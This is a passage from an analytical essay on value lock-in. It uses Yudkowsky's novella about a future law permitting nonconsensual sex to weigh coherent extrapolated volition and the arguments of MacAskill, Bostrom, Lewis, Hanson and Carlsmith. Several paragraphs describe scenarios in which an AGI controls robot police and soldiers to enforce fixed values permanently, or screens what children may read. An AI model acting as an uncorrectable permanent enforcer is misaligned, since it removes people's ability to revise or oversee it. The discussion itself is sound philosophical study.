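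Yudkowsky thought that people should extrapolate one another's wishes only over short distances, because they are bad at predicting them and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". The ancients therefore couldn't overrule their children by claiming to know what the children wanted deep down. By the same rule, nobody should ignore a sexual refusal because they think the other person would really enjoy it.

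He also asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he expected most of them to recoil from interracial marriage, and perhaps to wonder whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. He was certain that something about even a good future would horrify us too. His guesses included the end of private property, and he also wrote, "Maybe rape will be legal." He had therefore thought of the novella's law nearly five years before he published the story, as an example of what a veto by the past might block.

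Yudkowsky did consider allowing a veto by a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could refuse to start the AI, but they could not adjust the result to their own taste. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. The Confessor seems to draw a similar distinction when he says he is only stepping in front of a bullet. But Yudkowsky's off switch was supposed to leave humanity no worse off than before, whereas destroying an inhabited star system leaves it worse off.

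### Archimedes and the morals of one age

Yudkowsky wanted his proposal to leave room for moral growth, so that an AI could discover which of today's ordinary practices we would come to see as crimes. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later illustrated the danger of leaving no such room by asking what would have happened if Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece. The Greeks accepted slavery, so the mind would have gone on accepting it.

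Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that Archimedes' machine would need some way to recognize at least part of our morality as progress rather than instability, even though he knew no more about ethics than his contemporaries. They posed this as an open problem. Letting the machine's morals change at random would not have helped, because most random changes would be foolish. Archimedes should not have tried to build a "super" version of Greek ethics either.

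Yudkowsky had already used Archimedes in *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), a thought experiment about a telephone to the past that transmits ways of thinking instead of words. If someone today tells Archimedes that women should have the vote, he hears that Syracuse should install a virtuous tyrant, because each is its own culture's idea of wise government. A clever argument designed to reach a modern conclusion becomes one for the privileges of rich men. Archimedes hears doubt about his own culture only if the speaker genuinely doubts theirs. In *Chronophone Motivations* (2007), Yudkowsky explained that he was looking for ways of thinking that work "when you don't know your destination in advance".

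A general rule about which generation should win works poorly whether it favors the old or the young. If the ancients had followed the rule "Forbid whatever your memories tell you is terrible", they might have stopped Akon's law, but the same rule would have helped an old slaveholder resist abolition. "Let the young decide" would have helped abolition but also let the sterilization laws through. Even "always get consent" might reach Archimedes as advice to ask a woman's father, who normally arranged her marriage.

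### Extrapolating the law from both generations

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what each generation would think of the law with more knowledge and more time to think. It would start with what the ancients would want if they knew how the law had turned out and how unwanted sex feels to people raised without fear of violence. That knowledge might answer an objection based on expected injuries, but not the objection that one person has refused.

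The Confessor is a rough test of this. He has had centuries to think and has lived among the young, yet he never calls the law right. But he is one fictional character, and his silence is limited evidence. Living under the law may also have changed him without improving his judgement.

If the AI started with the young, it would have to give them the knowledge they lack. Akon's extrapolated self would know what the ancients remember. He might conclude that the ban on nonconsensual sex had been wise, or only that it had suited a violent age. His concern for the unwilling Babyeater children already gives him part of an argument against legalization.

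Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement of the proposal, gives examples of changes in moral belief that could count as progress, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. The examples don't include forgetting, and Akon's confidence rests partly on not knowing what the ban was for, which counts against it by Yudkowsky's own standard. The people who passed the law may have had better reasons, since they were the ancients' children and could have asked their parents about the past.

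Perhaps both generations would eventually agree that people may begin without asking but must stop if told "no". In that case, both would have needed to learn more, but neither would have needed to overrule the other. If they continued to disagree, Arbital suggests that the AI should stay out of the matter, just as it would let people choose their own pizza toppings. But leaving a law on consent alone isn't neutral, because the law either protects a person who refuses or it doesn't.

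In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested listening more carefully for "no" than for "yes", so that a strong and settled objection from 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. That would help the opponents of the law. But he soon described the rule as only a guess about how a pleasant future might work, and he refused to write any inalienable rights into the starting design. He expected a later system to include a bill of rights, perhaps a permanent one, but thought he would get at least three wrong if he listed ten himself. A right to refuse sex would therefore depend on what extrapolated humanity wanted.

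The answer would also depend on when the AI was switched on, because the proposal starts from the people alive at the time. Many people may have remembered the old world when the law passed, but hardly any who do are left by Akon's day. Arbital defends the choice of living people as a simple line that includes everyone in the present political process. A commenter there replied that others could just as well demand equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or a share for future generations. The starting group makes no difference if all these groups would eventually agree. Otherwise, the old and the young would still be in conflict, and whoever chose the starting group could decide which of them won.

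## Locking in present values: arguments for and against

Nobody in the novella can make a law permanent. If the ancients had seized power and restored the ban on nonconsensual sex, a later generation could have overthrown them and lifted it again. Yudkowsky ruled out the most likely way to make a law permanent when he decided that artificial intelligence never worked in this future. Several philosophers and AI researchers think it will work in ours and that people alive today may be able to lock in their values for everyone who comes after them, but they disagree about whether anyone should.

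### How a society could fix its values

The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea of value lock-in to a wide audience with his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a world government or a dominant AI could bring it about. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that can do any mental work a person can. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that AGI could preserve detailed values and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

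MacAskill describes how values could be locked in in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and gives it control of the robots that serve as police and soldiers. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. From time to time it restarts an original copy to check that the later ones have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

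A government could acquire all of this gradually. If it could secure its power for ten years, it could use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. It could also choose what its citizens want. Most new minds may be artificial, and their makers will choose their preferences and perhaps those of human children. People designed never to rebel might be as contented as Akon, and MacAskill points out that a dictator would have no need to spy on them.

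He also counts the end of death as a cause of lock-in, since the old would no longer make way for the young. In the novella, the ancients didn't die and still lost the argument over the law, which suggests that ending death isn't enough. In his Overcoming Bias review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson makes the general point that cities, clubs and firms can outlive all their members, yet their values change, and that software can last forever but tends to rot. He thinks that only a power that had taken over the world could freeze its values, and he doubts that any AI will improve suddenly enough to let someone do that. The stored originals fairly answer the point about rot, since no firm can wake its founders and ask them, but they don't show that anyone will gain so much power.

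Language models may already have a milder effect. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn people's opinions, repeat them to users, and later learn from what those users write. They found that the variety of ideas in real conversations with OpenAI's models fell after new versions came out. This decline is consistent with the loop but could have other causes, and people could still reverse it.

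### Slavery and the case for an open future

Wyman-McCarthy (2023) recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the slave trade at all saw it as a fact that couldn't be changed. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. If Britain had locked in its values in 1750, it would have kept both. This is MacAskill's main argument against lock-in, and it applies to almost any earlier date too. He writes in *Better Futures* (2025) that most people since the invention of farming have lived with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and that often even the victims didn't see these things as wrong.

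Some people did try to make slavery permanent. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making this irrevocable. The Civil War began a few weeks later, and too few states ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses ancient Rome in the same way in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thinks a small group may have to use powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe, but that it would be a tragedy if the group also decided what the future should value. He thinks they should leave that question to "some healthy process that allows for moral growth", so that the future could be good on its own terms, as the present is good on terms the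 Romans would not have chosen.

MacAskill, following the historian Christopher Brown, holds that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. The loss of the American colonies had made many Britons unusually willing to hear moral criticism of their empire, and a few activists took advantage of this. If good values arise partly by luck, they can also be lost through bad luck. Someone who accepts this history can therefore be glad that nobody locked in slavery and still have a reason to want its abolition locked in.

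How slavery ended matters too. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticizes MacAskill for crediting moral persuasion and leaving out Toussaint Louverture, John Brown and Lincoln, along with the money governments paid to slaveowners. This is a little unfair, because MacAskill does list enslaved rebels among those who brought slavery down. But if revolt and war were necessary to end slavery, a society that protected free debate but made rebellion impossible might have kept it.

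MacAskill admires Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who used eccentric street theatre to shame slaveowners, and keeps a picture of him on his desk. Lay's contemporaries mocked him, and MacAskill wants a future with room for people like him. But the first person in the history of Akon's society to propose legalizing nonconsensual sex was presumably mocked too. A society that listens to its heretics will hear from people like both of them, and it needs a way to tell them apart that doesn't rely on their unpopularity.

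### The fear of losing what matters

C. S. Lewis gave the classic warning about the other danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation with enough science and control over education to make its descendants into whatever it pleased. Its planners, whom he called the conditioners, would treat traditional morality as something to engineer, which would leave them with only their own impulses as a guide. Everyone born later would have to live with the result.

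Lewis thought morality could improve. He considered "Do as you would be done by" a real advance on the older rule against doing to others what you would not want done to you, because anyone who accepted the older rule could see the point of the newer one. But he objected to people who throw out the morality they have inherited and start afresh. By this standard Akon's law looks bad, at least if it lets people override a refusal, because nobody who cared about consent could arrive at it by caring about consent more consistently.

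Yet Lewis's argument also counts against locking values in, because whoever did so would be deciding what all later generations are like. A passage quoted in *Notes on dynamism power and virtue* applies his idea to AI, suggesting that if the technology goes as well as Yudkowsky could hope, some people alive now could end up in much the same position as Lewis's conditioners. They might use their power to protect the traditional morality that the conditioners had abandoned, but their descendants would have no more say than the conditioners' descendants would.

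Hanson thinks people worry too much about changed descendants. In an essay quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he attributed our readiness to treat AIs as outsiders partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "simply fear of change". He regards AIs as descendants of a kind, and our biological descendants would also become very strange to us in time. Anyone who calls the prospect of strange AI descendants a catastrophe therefore needs to explain why the same change in our biological descendants isn't one.

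This is a good challenge to people who object only because the future will be unfamiliar. But most readers who object to Akon's law can point to a person who said no and was overruled, and they would object to the same thing in a society just like their own. Hanson, who worries about cultural drift, also distinguishes harmful changes from those that are merely strange, though he judges harm by whether a culture survives.

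The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees a deeper disagreement about trust behind these positions. In a 2024 series of essays on "otherness and control", he borrows the Chinese terms yin, for receiving and letting go, and yang, for acting and controlling. He uses the Babyeaters to illustrate why Yudkowsky leans heavily towards yang. Yudkowsky doesn't trust nature or intelligence alone to produce anything good, and he believes no higher power will put things right. Carlsmith calls this outlook "deep atheism" because it involves withdrawing trust from parents, teachers and traditions as well as from God.

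He then separates two claims that Yudkowsky tends to treat as one. The first is that reality could turn out to be terrible, which any honest inquirer has to admit. The second is that some particular thing, such as a parent or an institution, doesn't deserve our trust. That claim needs evidence, and the evidence may favor trust instead. Constant vigilance also has drawbacks, which may outweigh the danger it guards against. Applied to descendants, this means that we should assume neither that they will be wise nor that they will abandon every value we fail to lock in. How they are likely to act is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one value to another. Recent trends in law and opinion give more reason to trust them with consent than with, say, the treatment of animals that can't protest.

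### A narrow target

The arguments so far treat the future as going either well or badly. MacAskill's *Better Futures* asks how good a good future would be. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a typical future in which it survives is only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk to survival would then add 20% × 10%, or 2%, of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much. The 80% and 10% figures are close to his own views, and the argument depends mostly on the 10% figure.

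He defends it with Fin Moorhouse in the essay "No Easy Eutopia". They define a eutopia, Yudkowsky's word, as a future at least 90% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. On their scale, a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Few people would prefer the coin toss to a world they found wonderful, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

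Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, living in peace on a restored Earth and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. It could still go badly wrong in ways its inhabitants never notice. They might own digital minds that deserve rights, or give the vote to digital minds that soon outnumber everyone else. They might fill their lives with bliss when knowledge and friendship matter more, or the reverse. In many of these cases no choice is safe, because the right choice under one moral view is a disaster under another.

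One flaw can do so much damage, they suggest, because the value of a future may be a product of several factors rather than a sum. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the value is

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ.

The average factor is 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected value of *V* is 1/2ⁿ, which is about 0.03 with five factors. Even a future better than three quarters of the others has a *V* of about 0.034.

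Akon's society rates much lower if we multiply its scores than if we add them. Suppose it scores 0.95 each for peace, prosperity, health and kindness, but only 0.1 for respecting people's refusals. The average is 0.78, as we would expect for a very good society with one bad law. The product is 0.95⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.08, as we would expect for a society that has lost most of what it could have had. Readers who admire Akon's people despite the law seem to be adding, and those who can't overlook the law may be multiplying.

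MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplication with the example of someone whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression. The example works because the suffering spoils that person's enjoyment of everything else. A whole society is less like this, because some of Akon's fellow citizens may suffer badly under the law while others enjoy the peace and prosperity undisturbed. Multiplication is more convincing if everyone has to live knowing that the law lets others ignore their refusal.

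If the target is narrow, people who lock in present values will almost certainly miss it, and so will people who let their values drift at random. MacAskill and Moorhouse list both dangers. A narrow target favours a deliberate search, but searching is only worthwhile if people can recognize what they are looking for.

### Whether reflection would bring agreement

Coherent extrapolated volition relies on people's wishes converging as they learn and think more. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they would, at least closely enough. People with different outlooks now agree on health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about achievement will want very different things.

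Past moral progress is weak evidence that values will keep improving, partly because, as Yudkowsky's character Subhan argued, people judge the past by the values it produced. Some of that progress also depended on victims who could organize and protest, which the around 200 million chickens people kill each day cannot do.

They then consider what follows from different theories of ethics. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, careful people may discover them, but the facts could be so alien that nobody wants to act on them. If there are none, people may be happy to act on the conclusions they reach by reflection, but those conclusions may differ from person to person. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best. Yudkowsky's view, on which "right" refers to a standard that humans happen to share, falls between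 these cases. It is comforting only if the shared standard is precise enough to settle such disagreements.

Many people may not want to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that, after centuries of thought, they would decide to spend the money on strangers, but they will probably buy the present anyway. A person can want to help the poor without wanting to do *whatever turns out to be best*, and only the second wish would make them change their plans.

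A blogger took this idea further in 2025 with a scenario about Christian parents who homeschool their children. In it, AI doesn't take over, no dictator seizes power, and everyone gets a share of the wealth. AI has made the outside culture faster and much more manipulative, so parents are right to fear it. But AI has also made it easy to keep that culture out. It can write thousands of gripping novels that fit a church's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. An AI advises a pastor who asks how his congregation can keep its faith. If the church elders also stop dying, the congregation could still be teaching in the year 3000 that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

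In this scenario, well-meaning parents lock in values without a world government. A commenter defending Soares under his essay argued that Catholicism wouldn't survive reflection, because believers have to avoid certain true thoughts to maintain their faith. The scenario shows how an AI could help any group avoid such thoughts for ever. The people of Akon's world could use the same tools to keep their children from ever hearing why anyone once banned nonconsensual sex. Even without such tools, Akon grew up knowing almost nothing about the ban.

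MacAskill has nonetheless become more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5% to 10%, mainly because of the potential for trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants something on a cosmic scale, the majority can have our galaxy and the minority can have the rest, so each side gives up only what it hardly values. Threats could ruin such bargains, since a group could threaten to do something horrible unless others give it what it wants. Trade also requires that both sides be free to refuse. If one side may take what it wants without consent, as Akon's law perhaps allows in sex, it has no reason to bargain.

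### Conclusions, procedures and minimum protections

People who argue about lock-in often mean different things by it. A society could fix its *conclusions*, such as its complete list of sexual offences. It could fix a *procedure* for reaching new conclusions, such as free debate followed by a vote. Or it could fix a few *minimum protections* that no procedure may remove, such as a ban on slavery, and leave everything else open. The argument from slavery is mainly an argument against fixing conclusions, which very few of the writers discussed here defend.

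MacAskill favours procedures over a fixed set of values. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his view that if lock-in is coming anyway, open-minded and exploratory values should win, though he would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether. A writer in Prospect agrees that a society should commit itself to reason, reflection and empathy rather than to any one political, sexual or religious morality. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes the aim as a waystation from which a society could reach an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like. He expects that any utopia we designed today would appal our wiser descendants, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's argument about Franklin.

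A commenter on Soares's essay objected that "There is no neutral procedure." Someone has to decide who takes part, which arguments count, and how far people may move from where they began, and whoever decides will still influence the result. The commenter thought this was fine, as long as everyone admitted it. That seems right, and it means that a procedure needs defending just as a conclusion does, because "Let the better argument win" is itself a value, which the pastor in the scenario doesn't share.

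Hanson's objection is more practical. MacAskill has suggested that humanity might spend centuries reflecting before it does anything irreversible, and that it may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks MacAskill overlooked the risk that a power strong enough to make the whole world wait would also be strong enough to freeze its own values. MacAskill comes closer to acknowledging this risk in his later *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he warns that if the world committed itself only to some minimal moral norms, those norms might still lead step by step to a much fuller lock-in.

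AI developers already face a small version of this choice. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open ones that people are still learning about. It also sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone make weapons that could kill on a massive scale. Anthropic expects to revise the document, so it can change these prohibitions even though Claude may not break them.

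### A permanent rule on consent

The history of the marital exemption provides a test of the three kinds of lock-in. Suppose England could have locked something in permanently in 1736, when Hale's treatise appeared in print, or could do so today.

| What England fixes | In 1736 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole law on rape | Husbands can always force sex on their wives | Husbands never regain that power, but any mistakes we haven't noticed also become permanent |
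| Its way of making laws | A small minority of men chooses the lawmakers | Nearly all adults choose the lawmakers, who could still pass Akon's law |
| A right to have a refusal respected | Wives have no such right, because lawyers think they have already consented | Everyone has the right, and no parliament can take it away |

The novella warns against fixing the whole law in place, and doing so today would also be a mistake. Current law contains judgements about deception, drunkenness and age on which thoughtful people still disagree. A later society might also change its default of consent without wronging anyone, as some of the novella's readers imagined, and fixing the whole law would prevent that.

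The minimum protection does much better, and few permanent rules would have such a favorable trade-off. It would leave the default open and rule out only the version of Akon's law that overrides refusals. Humanity would lose the benefit if that version were an improvement, but willing partners could still have the excitement that Akon values. If the law were as bad as it sounds, the rule would prevent an enormous amount of harm.

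Such a rule depends less on one sexual morality than it seems to, because respect for refusals also underlies free debate and fair trade. Anyone who wants a society to explore different values therefore has a reason to protect it. Still, the table shows that a generation can make permanent only the protections it has already discovered. Lawmakers in 1736 might sincerely have voted for a permanent right to refuse and still excluded wives. We may be excluding somebody too, so later generations should be able to extend the right even if they can't abolish it.

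Germany's 1949 constitution comes fairly close to this. It forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity, but later courts and parliaments can add to what the principle protects. The German people could still replace the whole constitution, whereas an AGI that enforced a rule forever might leave people no way to replace it.

The rule's effect would also depend on who interpreted it. Couples who agree on a safeword have decided that "no" doesn't mean stop, and an AGI that took the rule literally would treat them as criminals. MacAskill's imagined government would settle doubtful cases by waking the original copy, which would know exactly what the rule was intended to mean. But the original intention is the wrong guide for a right whose meaning has improved. If the House of Lords had been able to consult Hale in 1991, he would have told them that the wife had consented by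 marrying. The judges reached a better answer because they were free to read an old law in a new way. But judges with that freedom could also abolish the right in practice, by ruling that everyone who lives in a society like Akon's has consented in advance.
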